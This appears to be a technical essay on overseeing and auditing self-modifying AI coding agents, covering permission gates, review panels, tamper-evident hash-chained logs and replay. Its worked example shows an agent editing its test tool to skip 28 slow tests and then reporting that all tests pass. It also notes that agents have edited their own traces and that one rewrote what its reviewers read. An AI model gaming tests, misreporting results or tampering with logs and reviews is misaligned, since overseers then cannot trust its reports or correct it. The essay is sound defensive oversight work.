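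In Claude Code, a classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. In Codex, a second agent can review requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trying to finish a task may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer is meant to stop "broad or persistent security weakening", among other things, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

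Neither system seems likely to stop the edit to `run_tests`. Skipping slow tests is reversible and destroys nothing, so Claude Code's classifier probably wouldn't block it. If the tool's file is inside the workspace, the edit stays within Codex's sandbox and may never reach the reviewing agent. In Claude Code, an explicit rule to ask before edits to the tools folder would help, because the harness applies such rules before it runs the classifier.

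There is some evidence that people review better when software selects the cases for them. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on agents that misbehave covertly. Sending people only flagged cases improved detection by about 15% over having them oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But she warns that the experiment didn't involve production code review, and that a 1% rate can still overwhelm reviewers. At that rate, a monitor produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions it checks.

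### YoloFS

YoloFS, a Linux filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, reduces prompts by letting the agent work on provisional copies of files. It sits between the agent's commands and the real files, and it has three main parts.

YoloFS stages an agent's changes. The agent sees them, but the original files stay the same until the user reviews and commits the changes. The agent can't commit them itself. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and gives the agent the copy. It keeps a map from each path to a staged copy, an original file or a mark that the file no longer exists.

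Snapshots show what each command did. By default, YoloFS adds a marker to a journal after every command and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices a mistake, it can "travel" back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them.

Progressive permission deals with actions that the user can't undo, such as reading a password. Each path has one of five policies:

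- `allow` permits everything.
- `read-only` permits reading and running a file but not changing it.
- `write-ask` permits reading and running, and asks before a change.
- `ask` asks before any access.
- `deny` blocks all access.

A folder's policy applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When an operation needs the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, operation and process name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the operation. Only the user can answer prompts or change rules, because the kernel recognises the agent's processes and rejects such requests from them. The journal also records prompts, refusals and rule changes.

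To test self-correction, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. For example, a "lint" command deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the remaining 3 it accepted the changes, but they were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

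Those three cases are the closest to the edited test tool because the damage looked as though it served the task. In one, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent treated this as normal for a deployment. Skipping slow tests looks reasonable in the same way, so an agent that had just made the edit would be unlikely to reverse it after seeing it in a list of changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easier to notice than it would be among hundreds of changes in a real build.

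Zhong and colleagues counted prompts on another 112 tasks, each consisting of a single file operation.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of permission prompts in Claude Code, but Codex needed just as few without it. A program answered every prompt by allowing the action, so the experiment measured how often users would be interrupted, not how well they would decide.

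YoloFS is also fast. The time to read and write a large staged file differed by at most 2% from Ext4, an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a longer test of Linux kernel development, the only added time was the 3.5 seconds needed to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, a standard way of layering changes over existing files, was 18% slower than YoloFS in that test and couldn't handle more than about 50 snapshots.

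For the date-parsing run, the user could set the tools folder to `read-only`. The agent could then run `run_tests` but not edit it, whichever command it tried. YoloFS attaches its rules to paths, not versions, and saves them for future sessions. A general grant that allowed one edit to the file would also allow the next, so a team would need to add its own version checks and expiry. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't undo a call that changes something on a remote server.

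### Reviews that can stop a change

A review is useful only if a refusal changes what happens next. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that her agent wasn't supposed to make alone, and an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a component was missing, and commands could run without the check that the queue was supposed to enforce. In another of her systems, a hook was meant to require a reproducible failure before the agent changed any code, but it stopped doing so when a program it needed was missing.

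Jarmak calls a review advisory if the action can go ahead after a refusal, and effective if the refusal blocks it. In hugobowne's workshop agent, which reloads its tools whenever their file changes, a review of the edit to `run_tests` would be advisory, because the next call would load the new code even if the reviewer had refused it. If the review were effective, the harness would load only approved versions.

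Jarmak lists four conditions for a person to control a gate, taken from a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024). The person must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence in time, judge without being forced towards one answer, and be prepared to do the job. The framework hasn't been tested empirically, but a team can check its own gate against it. In a contained environment, the team can refuse a proposed edit and see whether the old tool still runs. It can then disable the approval service and repeat the test. If the edited tool loads while the service is down, the gate fails open.

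Jarmak also distinguishes mechanical gates, which block an action until a condition holds, from attentional gates, which ask a person to decide. A mechanical gate can check the wrong thing. For example, one that hashes only the file of `run_tests` would miss an edit to the test program's configuration. With an attentional gate, the person can approve a change without reading it. For an edit to a test tool, it makes sense to use both, with a fixed check that counts the tests and a person who decides whether skipping any is acceptable.

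An instruction to the agent is neither kind of gate. In 56 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of them, the harness had dropped the instruction from the context while shortening a long conversation.

### Keeping a tool that the agent wrote

A tool that helped with one task may be a poor choice for later ones. Garralda-Barrio therefore separates creating a tool from adopting it, and proposes five stages: experimental, validated, trusted, canonical and deprecated. Each change would come with a short contract that names the part it modifies, the failure it addresses, the expected improvement, what must stay the same, a test that could prove the change wrong, and the conditions for undoing it.

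For the edit at step 12, the failure is the timeout, the expected improvement is a faster run, and all 240 tests must still run. A simple check would compare the lists of tests that the old and new versions run, and the edit would fail it. A version that ran the tests in parallel might pass.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent with a similar review. Ouroboros edits its own prompts, tools and core code, and accepted edits become part of the harness for later tasks. The owner chooses one of three modes. Light mode blocks edits to the agent's own repository. Advanced mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and pro mode also allows edits to those files if they pass review.

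An edit goes through these steps before the agent can commit it:

1. Fixed checks examine things like the version number and the size of the change.
2. The harness computes a fingerprint of the proposed change.
3. A panel of language models reviews it. If too few reviewers respond, the result can't count as a clean pass.
4. The harness computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it has changed.

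Any write after the review cancels the approval, so the agent can't get one version approved and commit another. As with other grants, the approval applies to a single version, here a version of the whole harness. The agent does not control the emergency stop or the spending limit.

The longest-running public instance, Hope, had been operating for 161 days by August 2026. It had made 1,085 commits to its own code, and the panel had reviewed 1,522 attempted edits. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. If it had always blocked that share, only about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. Either the panel used to be more lenient or many commits didn't go through the counted reviews. The figures also don't show how many of the blocked edits were harmful, or how many harmful ones passed.

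The benchmark results don't settle this either, because Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with self-editing switched off. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots. If the agent considers 28 slow tests unimportant, a panel of similar models might agree, so a fixed count of the tests is a useful addition.

The agent can also affect what its reviewers read. When Hope's in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long, the agent rewrote the code that selects files for those reviews. The repair was useful, but a similar edit could leave out the file that matters most. Changing what reviewers read should therefore require the same permission as changing the rules.

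## Writing a log that can be trusted

A reviewer who wasn't present learns about versions and permission decisions from the log, so a manifest or a refusal is only as useful as the entry that records it. Most harnesses save a transcript of messages. In Jarmak's example, an agent seems to have sent the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may contain two messages and two responses, but it usually can't show whether the payment service acted twice or one action was recorded twice. Jarmak recommends typed entries, with separate types for model responses, tool requests and changes of state. The case for them is that reviewers can use them to answer questions that a transcript leaves open, but none of the work she cites compares the two approaches in a controlled study.

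### What each entry should contain

The harness should write an entry for every model request, tool call, refusal, file change and reload. One step by the agent usually produces several entries.

| Field | What it holds | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | A counter that rises by one with each entry | Two events in the same millisecond have no order, and a deleted entry leaves no gap |
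| Time | The time in UTC, and whose clock gave it | The reviewer can't match the entry with a provider's outage or a server's own log |
| Actor | The agent, user, harness or outside server responsible, with an identifier | The reviewer blames the agent for something the harness did |
| Cause | The order number of the entry that led to this one | Neighbouring entries look like cause and effect when they aren't |
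| Manifest in force | The hash of the runtime manifest at that moment | Two calls to `run_tests` look the same although the code differed |
| Requested action | The tool's name and the full arguments, as the model sent them | The reviewer can't tell whether the harness altered the call |
| Permission decision | Allowed or refused, and the rule or person that decided | An approved call looks like one that nobody checked |
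| Response | The output, the exit code and any error | A failed call looks like a successful one |
| Resulting state | Hashes of the repository and of anything else the action could change | A command that edited a file looks like one that only read it |

The order number matters more than the time, because a computer's clock can jump backwards when it synchronises. The cause field lets a program search for calls that can't be traced to an earlier decision. Jarmak suggests linking every tool call to the reasoning step that selected it. This would reveal any call attributed to a step that did not authorise it.

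A log also needs entries for refused calls. The release note for *v2.22.0* (2026) of Codeep, a coding agent, describes a new audit log that includes file reads and refused calls. Codeep's older journal left both out because it was meant for undoing file changes. A team could easily mistake a journal like that for a full record.

### The entry for a changed tool

An entry for a runtime mutation has the same fields, plus the old and new content hashes, the diff between the two versions, and the name of whoever approved the change. It also gives the order number of the first call that could use the new version. A clock time would be ambiguous, because a call already in progress may finish under the old code.

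In the date-parsing run, step 12 produces four entries. Entry 45 records the agent's request to edit the file of `run_tests`, and entry 46 records that the file changed. Entry 47 records that the harness is about to reload the tool, and entry 48 that the reload has finished. This is entry 48, with invented numbers, times and fingerprints:

| Field | Entry 48 |
|---|---|
| Order number | 48 (step 12) |
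| Time | 14:07:32.418 UTC, harness's clock |
| Actor | Harness, live reload |
| Cause | Entry 46: the agent changed the file of `run_tests` |
| Manifest in force | M1 |
| Requested action | Load `run_tests` from the changed file |
| Permission decision | Allowed by a standing setting: reload changed tools automatically |
| Response | Loaded without error |
| Resulting state | Manifest M2; repository still R2 |
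| Part changed | Code of `run_tests` |
| Old hash, new hash | `3c5a`, `91d4` |
| Difference | Adds `-m "not slow"` to the test command |
| Tests selected | 240 before, 212 after |
| Approved by | Nobody |
| First call affected | Entry 49 (step 13) |

The difference shows that the tool now leaves out tests marked as slow, but not how many there are. To log the number of tests selected, the harness has the test program list the tests under each version of the tool.

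If no one approved a change, the harness should write "nobody" in the approval row instead of leaving it empty, because an empty row could also mean that someone approved the change and the recorder missed the approval. In this case, the user had allowed edits to the tools folder and switched on live reload, which together let the new version load without anyone seeing it.

If the harness had refused to load the new version, the entry would need the same details, because the agent might then delete its draft, leaving the log as the only evidence of what it had tried to do.

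### Keeping observations apart from the model's account

When the agent reports at step 19 that all tests pass, the log should record this as a statement by the model, linked to the test run behind it, and not as a test result. Jarmak makes the same point about progress notes, which an agent writes from a context that may already be wrong. As evidence of completion, she wants something from the place where the effect happened, such as a tool's response, a commit identifier or a fresh reading of the state.

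*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging framework that separates the two kinds of evidence. Its operational records hold the method the agent called, the result and the duration. Its "cognitive" records hold the plans and reasoning that appear in the model's output. Both carry the same identifiers, so a reviewer can compare the stated plan with the action. The framework finds reasoning by looking for particular markers, tags and fields, so it would miss reasoning in an unexpected format.

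A stated plan is useful evidence of why an agent made an edit. If the agent wrote at step 12 that it would skip the slow tests while it worked on the parser, a later edit that skips them looks more like a shortcut than an attempt to hide a failure. But the plan is only the model's explanation, and it may not be the reason for the edit.

When an agent can edit its tools, some tool output needs the same caution. At step 12, the agent partly rewrote the code that prints "all tests passed", so after that step the message is weaker evidence about the project. The log can still record as fact that the harness received the message. The exit code is also weaker evidence, because the edited tool produces it too. A list of executed tests that the harness collects itself would be better.

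The recorder can also get an observation wrong. Codeep's release note reports that the log showed three runs as successful when they had failed at the model provider, and it calls such an entry "worse than no record". The recorder checked only for exceptions, the signals that a program raises when something fails. Several kinds of failure, including a rejected request and a user pressing stop, ended the run without raising one.

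It is safer to mark every run as "unknown" at the start and change this to "successful" only on positive evidence, such as a complete final response from the provider. A team can test its recorder by disconnecting the network during one run, using an invalid key in another and pressing stop in a third, then checking the log entry for each.

### The gap between an effect and its record

Jarmak describes an agent that asks for a new support ticket. The ticket service creates ticket 8421, but the harness crashes before it saves the response, so the log contains no result for a ticket that exists. Recording the result first wouldn't help, because a crash could then leave a record of a ticket that doesn't exist.

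The harness can't close this gap, but it can make the gap visible by writing two entries. It saves an intent entry to disk before it acts, and a completion entry after it receives the response. When someone reads the log after a crash, there are four possibilities:

| Intent entry | Completion entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The harness didn't start the action |
| Yes | Yes | The action ended with the recorded result |
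| Yes | No | The action may or may not have taken effect |
| No | Yes | An entry is missing, or the recorder is faulty |

If an intent entry has no matching completion, someone has to check the actual state. This is easy for the edit at step 12. If the file's hash is `3c5a`, the edit didn't happen, and if it is `91d4`, it did. Any other hash suggests that the crash interrupted the write.

It is harder to tell whether the reload happened, because the loaded code was lost when the process crashed. When the harness restarts, it will probably load whatever is on disk. If that is the edited version, the restart completes the change, so the harness needs to write a new manifest with "restart" as the cause.

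For an outside service, the harness can repeat the request with the same identifier, known as an idempotency key. A service that supports these keys recognises the duplicate and returns the first result instead of acting again. If the service doesn't support them, Jarmak's system stops and prompts a person to check.

Jarmak tested this by killing two versions of a program just after each had requested a merge of a code change. The simple version restarted, requested the merge again and reported success. The version with an intent entry made only one request, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. She considers the reported failure more reliable because it preserved the uncertainty about the merge.

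Each intent entry should cover only one action. In another of her systems, a harmless read and an irreversible change shared one record. When the read failed, the system marked both as finished, although it had never made the change, and stopped reporting the change. A monitoring program that relied on the same record also stopped reporting.

### A chain of three entries

Anyone with write access to an ordinary log file can easily edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable because each entry contains the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers that value.

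Real logs typically use SHA-256, which takes too long to work out by hand. The example below uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Number recorded | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tests started at step 11 | 240 | 0 | 37 × 0 + 240 = 240 | 240 |
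| B: tests skipped by the edit at step 12 | 28 | 240 | 37 × 240 + 28 = 8,908 | 908 |
| C: tests run at step 13 | 212 | 908 | 37 × 908 + 212 = 33,808 | 808 |

Suppose someone changes the 28 in entry B to 0 to hide the skipped tests. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 8,880, so the hash should be 880, but the log has 908. If the forger also replaces that hash with 880, it no longer matches the previous hash recorded in entry C, which is still 908.

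The toy rule is easy to cheat. Writing 1,028 instead of 28 in entry B gives 9,908, which ends in the same three digits, so the change goes unnoticed. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

halo-record, an open-source package for recording what agents do, uses the same principle. To compute a record's hash, it takes every field except the hash itself, including the hash of the previous record. It arranges them in the standard form that RFC 8785 defines, so that the same data always produce the same text, and applies SHA-256. The first record has 64 zeros as its previous hash. Anyone can repeat the calculation without a key or permission from the company that ran the agent.

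Every entry should also include the version of the log format. The documentation of waxseal, another library for hash-chained logs, describes a production system that began hashing more fields but didn't mark which entries used the new rule. Every older entry then failed the hash check, as though someone had tampered with it.

### Missing entries and outside witnesses

A forger who controls the whole log can still hide a change by recomputing the hashes that follow it. After changing the 28 to 0 and the hash of entry B to 880, they recompute the hash of entry C as 37 × 880 + 212 = 32,772, which gives 772. The altered log is then consistent. A program could quickly do the same to a million entries.

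halo-record's documentation is open about this. An operator can delete a bad day and recompute the later hashes, or never write some records at all, and the chain will pass every check. The package's answer is a witness, an outside party that periodically receives the number of records and the latest hash. The witness doesn't need the records themselves, so their contents stay private.

In the toy example, the witness would hold "3 entries, latest hash 808". The altered log also has three entries, but it fails the comparison because its latest hash is 772. If the forger instead deleted entry B and recomputed entry C, the log would fail because it would have two entries and end in hash 92.

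The witness can detect changes only to entries that existed when it last received a count and a hash. If the harness sends these every ten minutes and the date-parsing run takes eight, someone might delete all of the run's entries before the witness receives a count and hash that cover them. The harness should therefore also send them at the start of a run, after every runtime mutation and at the end.

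A witness also can't detect that the recorder failed to log an action. halo-record calls the result of its comparison a "completeness verdict", which is too strong, because the comparison only counts recorded entries. Finding an unrecorded action takes a second source, such as the model provider's list of requests or a tool server's log. The state hashes can also reveal unrecorded changes. If one entry leaves the repository in state R2 and the next action begins in R3, something changed the files without an entry.

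The log's reader must trust the witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* notes that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund the package through a hosted witness service. The argument still holds, because anyone can check it using the three entries above. Kuan told Help Net Security that by August 2026 most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

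### Signatures and trusted timestamps

Anyone can compute a hash, but producing a digital signature requires a private key, so only the signature identifies who wrote an entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, adds optional signatures to the hash chain so that a signer can't later deny having written an entry. Signatures protect the log from outsiders, and from the agent if it can't read the key, but not from the key's owner, who can rewrite the log and sign it again.

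A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service that signs a hash of the data together with the current time, which shows that the data existed by then. If someone invents an approval the day after the edit at step 12, they can't get a timestamp from the day of the edit. But a timestamp doesn't prove that the time written inside an entry is right. An entry written at 14:07 could still give 13:50 as the time of the approval.

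The latest hash depends on every earlier entry, so one signature or timestamp on that hash covers the whole log up to that point. The harness doesn't need to contact the timestamp service at every step.

Software makers haven't agreed on a log format. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a proposal posted with the IETF, which publishes many internet standards, lists seven other drafts for recording what agents do. One of them, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), gives the log to an independent custodian, whose rules for accepting records include a check that the sequence is complete. These drafts may expire without becoming standards, so a team that adopts one should make sure it can export its logs.

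### Where the recorder should run

All of this fails if the agent controls the recorder. The agent could write a false entry with a valid hash, and the witness would then confirm that nobody had altered it. In tests, AI agents that could edit their own traces have done so.

The recorder should therefore run as a separate process under its own user account, or on another machine. The agent's side should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The signing key and the recorder's settings must also be inaccessible to the agent. Codeep has a command that turns off its log, which is stored in a folder inside the project, where coding agents can usually write. A team using a similar log should block the agent's access to that folder and copy each entry elsewhere as it arrives.

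Many recorders run inside the agent's own process because they are easier to install there. *AgentTrace* wraps each of the agent's public methods in code that writes a log entry before and after the method runs. A live reload that replaces a method may also remove its wrapper, and the new version would then run unrecorded unless the harness wraps it again.

*AgentTrace* also never lets a logging failure stop the agent. This is sensible for debugging because a missing entry does little harm. If the log has to serve as evidence, however, the harness should not load a changed tool until the recorder has confirmed the intent entry. During a logging outage, it could still allow simple file reads and later add an entry marking the gap.

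A recorder can also run in the operating system. AgentSight, which AlSayyad and colleagues discuss as related work, matches the agent's prompts with events in the system's kernel. A recorder there could detect a change to the `run_tests` file whichever command made it, but it would record little about why the change was made. With one recorder in the harness and another in the operating system, a reviewer can compare the two logs.

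Keeping a copy of the log on another machine also helps after a serious incident. Kuan cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents took roughly 17,600 actions. He says the company reported that it could retrieve only some of the agents' logs.

### Secrets, storage and retention

Tool outputs can include passwords, customer data and private source code, so a complete log is also a security risk. Codeep leaves file contents out of its log but keeps the commands, and it advises users to treat the log like their shell history. halo-record stores a hash and a short summary of each argument after removing sensitive values. Help Net Security reports that halo-record finds these values by matching common patterns, so a password in an unusual format could still be logged.

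Hashing doesn't always hide a value either. Someone who suspects that a hash stands for a four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possibilities and look for a match. A long random value, called a salt, prevents this if it is added to the code before hashing and kept secret.

It's better to keep the contents in a separate encrypted store and put only their salted hashes in the chain. The contents are still needed, because hashes alone don't show that the new `run_tests` skips tests. With this setup, the team can delete a password or a customer's data, along with the salt, without breaking the chain. Each deletion needs its own entry recording who made it, when and why. Emirdag's draft includes a similar mechanism called a redaction receipt.

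A separate store also saves space, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 5 kilobytes, saving every request of a 300-step session in full takes about 226 megabytes. Saving each message once and recording each request as a list of 32-byte hashes takes about 2.9 megabytes, with 1.5 for the messages and about 1.4 for the hashes.

Keeping everything forever is a poor policy because it costs more over time and leaves more sensitive material for someone to steal. Drawing on Chan and colleagues (2024), Jarmak also warns that permanent identifiers can reveal relationships between users and agents, and that a central log gives its owner great power to observe people. She recommends deciding at the design stage who can access the log, what to redact and how long to keep records.

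Different parts of the log can have different retention periods. Manifests, mutation entries and old versions of tools are small, so a team can probably keep them for as long as the resulting code is in use. It could delete full tool outputs sooner. Identifiers that prevent duplicate actions must remain for as long as the harness might retry a request, because without them the same request could take effect twice.

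### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Many teams already send monitoring data through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software does. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for events and fields, so software from different companies can read the same data. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives a tool call the operation name `execute_tool` and defines fields for the conversation's identifier, the requested model and the model that responded.

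A log that uses these conventions should record which version it follows, because they are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. All of this still had "Development" status in May 2026. The project has since moved the conventions to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*).

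The default settings also record too little for an audit. The conventions make the system instructions and the messages to the model optional, so a program records them only if someone turns this on. An older edition, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires that users be able to turn off the recording of prompts, for reasons that include privacy and data size. These are good reasons, but a team that accepts the defaults may find after an incident that it doesn't have the text the model read.

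One field records the agent's version, such as `1.0.0`, but that number wouldn't change when the agent edited `run_tests` unless the harness changed it. A team can add its own field for the hash of the manifest in force. It also needs to turn off sampling, the common practice of keeping only some of the monitoring data to save money. A sample is enough to estimate how slow a tool is, but it could easily leave out the single reload at step 12.

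Jarmak points out that two programs can identify the same model call even if neither can reconstruct how it changed the agent's state. OpenTelemetry is therefore better for sharing part of the log than for serving as the log itself. halo-record can import OpenTelemetry data into its chain and labels every record with its source, so a reviewer can tell imported records from those the package captured directly.

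### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

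Two groups have to keep the logs:

- Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the copy of the law in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*.
- Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have the same minimum under European Commission's *Article 26*. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* also limits this to logs under the deployer's control.

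In both cases the period must suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer than six months, and other laws may set a different one.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the text of the three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

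A system on the market before its compliance date must follow the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The *Digital Omnibus* also lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to check their compliance.

A coding agent that repairs a date parser isn't in any of the fields Cuatrecasas names, so these duties probably don't cover it. They could cover an agent that is part of a hiring system, for example. If that agent could rewrite its own tools, some of its edits might count as substantial modifications, and the log would have to help identify them.

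Article 12 leaves most of the design to the provider. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or witnesses, so a provider could satisfy its wording with a log that an administrator can edit. Six months may also be too short for the date-parsing example, because a bug that appears only on 29 February could take up to four years to show.

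## Replaying a recorded run

A reviewer with a trustworthy log of the date-parsing run can read it or use it to rerun parts of the session. People call both of these "replay", along with several activities in between, and success means something different for each. The table starts with the activity that tests the least.

| Activity | What runs | What a match establishes | What it leaves untested |
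|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | What the recorder captured, and in what order | Whether the record is true |
| Re-executing commands | The recorded edits and commands, without the model | The recorded actions account for the files and outputs | The harness, and the model's choices |
| Full replay | The harness code, which receives the recorded model and tool responses | With those responses, the code takes the same path | The model and the tools |
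| Partial replay | Some calls live, often with new code; the rest come from the record | What a change would have done in this situation | Other situations |

The later rows don't include the earlier ones. For example, re-executing the test command might reveal that someone had forged the line "all tests passed", but a full replay of the date-parsing run wouldn't, because it never starts a test.

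Systems use different names for their replay modes. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which deals with human approval in model-driven workflows, defines four, ranging from "Playback", which displays the stored trace without executing anything, to "Live Re-run", which repeats everything against live services. The paper evaluates only Playback. Anyone comparing products that offer replay should therefore check what each one executes during a replay.

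### Repeating the edits and commands

Re-execution has a strict standard with two criteria:

- **Edits.** Applying the agent's recorded edits to the commit it started from must reproduce exactly the files it committed.
- **Commands.** Running each recorded shell command again, in the same working directory, must reproduce its output byte for byte, including error messages.

The idea of replaying a recorded run comes from reproducible builds, where anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the distributed program. If replaying an agent's recorded edits doesn't produce its commit, the record is incomplete or something else changed the files. If a command's output differs from the recorded output, the command depended on something the record doesn't contain.

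Many ordinary commands fail the second criterion for harmless reasons:

- `pytest` prints how long the tests took.
- `git commit` prints a hash that depends on the time of the commit.
- `ls -l` prints modification times, which change in a fresh copy of the repository.
- `pip install` reports a download the first time and an existing package the next. It may also pick a newer version.
- `curl` fetches whatever a web page contains today.
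- `mkdir build` works once and then fails, unless the replay starts from a clean copy.

Package installation also caused the only mismatches in Varun's replays. A team can strip times and durations before comparing outputs, but it should write down every rule it uses to strip text. A rule that removed all numbers from test output would also hide the difference between 240 and 212.

The edits and commands have to run in their recorded order, because a test that runs before the edit it was meant to check will test the wrong version of the files. The test tool, `run_tests`, was also edited, at step 12. It is in the user's home directory, so restoring the starting commit doesn't restore the original tool. If the reviewer replays the session on the same machine without restoring the tool, the call at step 11 uses the edited version and passes, although the record shows a timeout. If the reviewer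 restores the original but doesn't repeat the edit, step 11 matches the record but step 13 times out. Both calls match only if the replay starts with the original tool and repeats the edit.

A mismatch like this is useful because it leads the reviewer to the tool, but it isn't guaranteed. On a faster machine, all 240 tests might finish within the time limit, and step 11 would differ from the record for a reason unrelated to the edit. When everything does match, the replay has skipped 28 tests, just as the recorded run did.

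### What full replay needs from the record

In a full replay, each of the harness's requests must get the response that was recorded for it, so the record must link each request to its response. A transcript often can't provide that link, as the example of the duplicated payment instruction showed.

Transcripts also leave out values that the harness used without showing them to the model. If the harness checks the clock to decide whether its list of tools has expired, a replay needs the recorded time.

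Replaying from a changed step also requires a record of which events depended on which. Suppose a reviewer wants to know what would have happened without the edit at step 12. The test result at step 13 and the report at step 19 depend on that edit, so they no longer apply, but a file that the agent read at step 3 is still good evidence. A transcript gives only the order of these events, so a program can't work out from it what to discard.

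The changed run also needs its own branch in the log. If its events overwrote those of the original run, the log could combine a test result from one run with a decision from the other. The log could then look consistent while describing a run that never took place.

### ActiveGraph

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime that makes the log the source of truth and derives everything else from it.

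1. Each thing that happens becomes an event in an append-only log. An event has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp, whoever or whatever produced it, and usually the event that caused it.
2. The runtime computes the agent's current state from the log. This state is a graph of objects, such as questions and claims, and the relations between them. No outside code can change the graph directly.
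3. Pieces of code called behaviours watch the graph for patterns, such as a claim that addresses an unanswered question. When the pattern appears, the behaviour runs. It may call a model or a tool, and it adds its results to the log as new events.
4. The runtime computes a hash of each model request, covering the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It finds the stored response by this hash. For a tool, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
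5. During replay, a behaviour that makes the same request gets the stored response, and the runtime makes no new model call.

This works only if the behaviours themselves are deterministic. They mustn't read the clock, draw random numbers or contact outside services except through the runtime, which records what they receive. ActiveGraph doesn't check this in advance, so a violation may not show until someone replays the run.

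Strict replay is designed to find such violations. The runtime reruns the behaviours, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. Permissive replay, the default when loading a run, uses every stored response that matches and sends the remaining requests to a live model. A behaviour that reads the clock passes permissive replay but fails strict replay. Strict replay is better for an audit because a reworded tool description changes the request's hash, and permissive replay would then add new model responses to the old run.

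A fork starts a new run from any event in an earlier run. It copies the events up to that point and continues with its own log, leaving the original run unchanged. If someone changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model or tool calls. ActiveGraph can then list the objects and relations that differ between the two runs.

Changes to an agent's rules and behaviours are events too. A reviewer could fork the date-parsing run at step 12, leave out the edit to `run_tests`, and compare the outcomes. Nakajima suggests using forks this way to evaluate agents that modify themselves, but hasn't built or tested such an agent. The runtime would need to detect edits made through the shell before it could log them as events.

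The demonstration researches three companies for an investor and writes a memo on each. It produces 671 events, 93 objects and 76 relations, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace a claim in a memo back to the document behind it and the model request that produced it. Two runs give byte-identical logs, but all model and tool responses come from files supplied with the software. The result therefore shows that the runtime is deterministic when its inputs are fixed. Nakajima doesn't claim that ActiveGraph improves task performance and doesn't measure whether it does.

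Replaying long runs is a practical problem because ActiveGraph can't yet start from a saved checkpoint. A run with a million events has to be replayed from the beginning.

### One key, two answers

ActiveGraph's key for tool responses, as the paper describes it, isn't sufficient for an agent that edits its tools. The date-parsing run contains two calls to `run_tests`, both without arguments:

| Step | Tool and arguments | Code of the tool | Repository | Recorded answer |
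|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | `run_tests`, none | `3c5a` | R2 | Timed out |
| 13 | `run_tests`, none | `91d4` | R2 | All tests passed |

The name and arguments are the same, so both answers share one key. The paper doesn't specify which answer a replay would receive, and three designs are plausible.

If the cache keeps the first answer, step 13 gets a timeout. Strict replay would stop there. Permissive replay might pass the timeout to a live model, which would then continue from a situation that never occurred in the recorded run. If the cache keeps the latest answer, step 11 gets the pass, and the replay seems to show the original 240-test tool succeeding. This error is worse because it hides the reason for the edit and supports the agent's final report.

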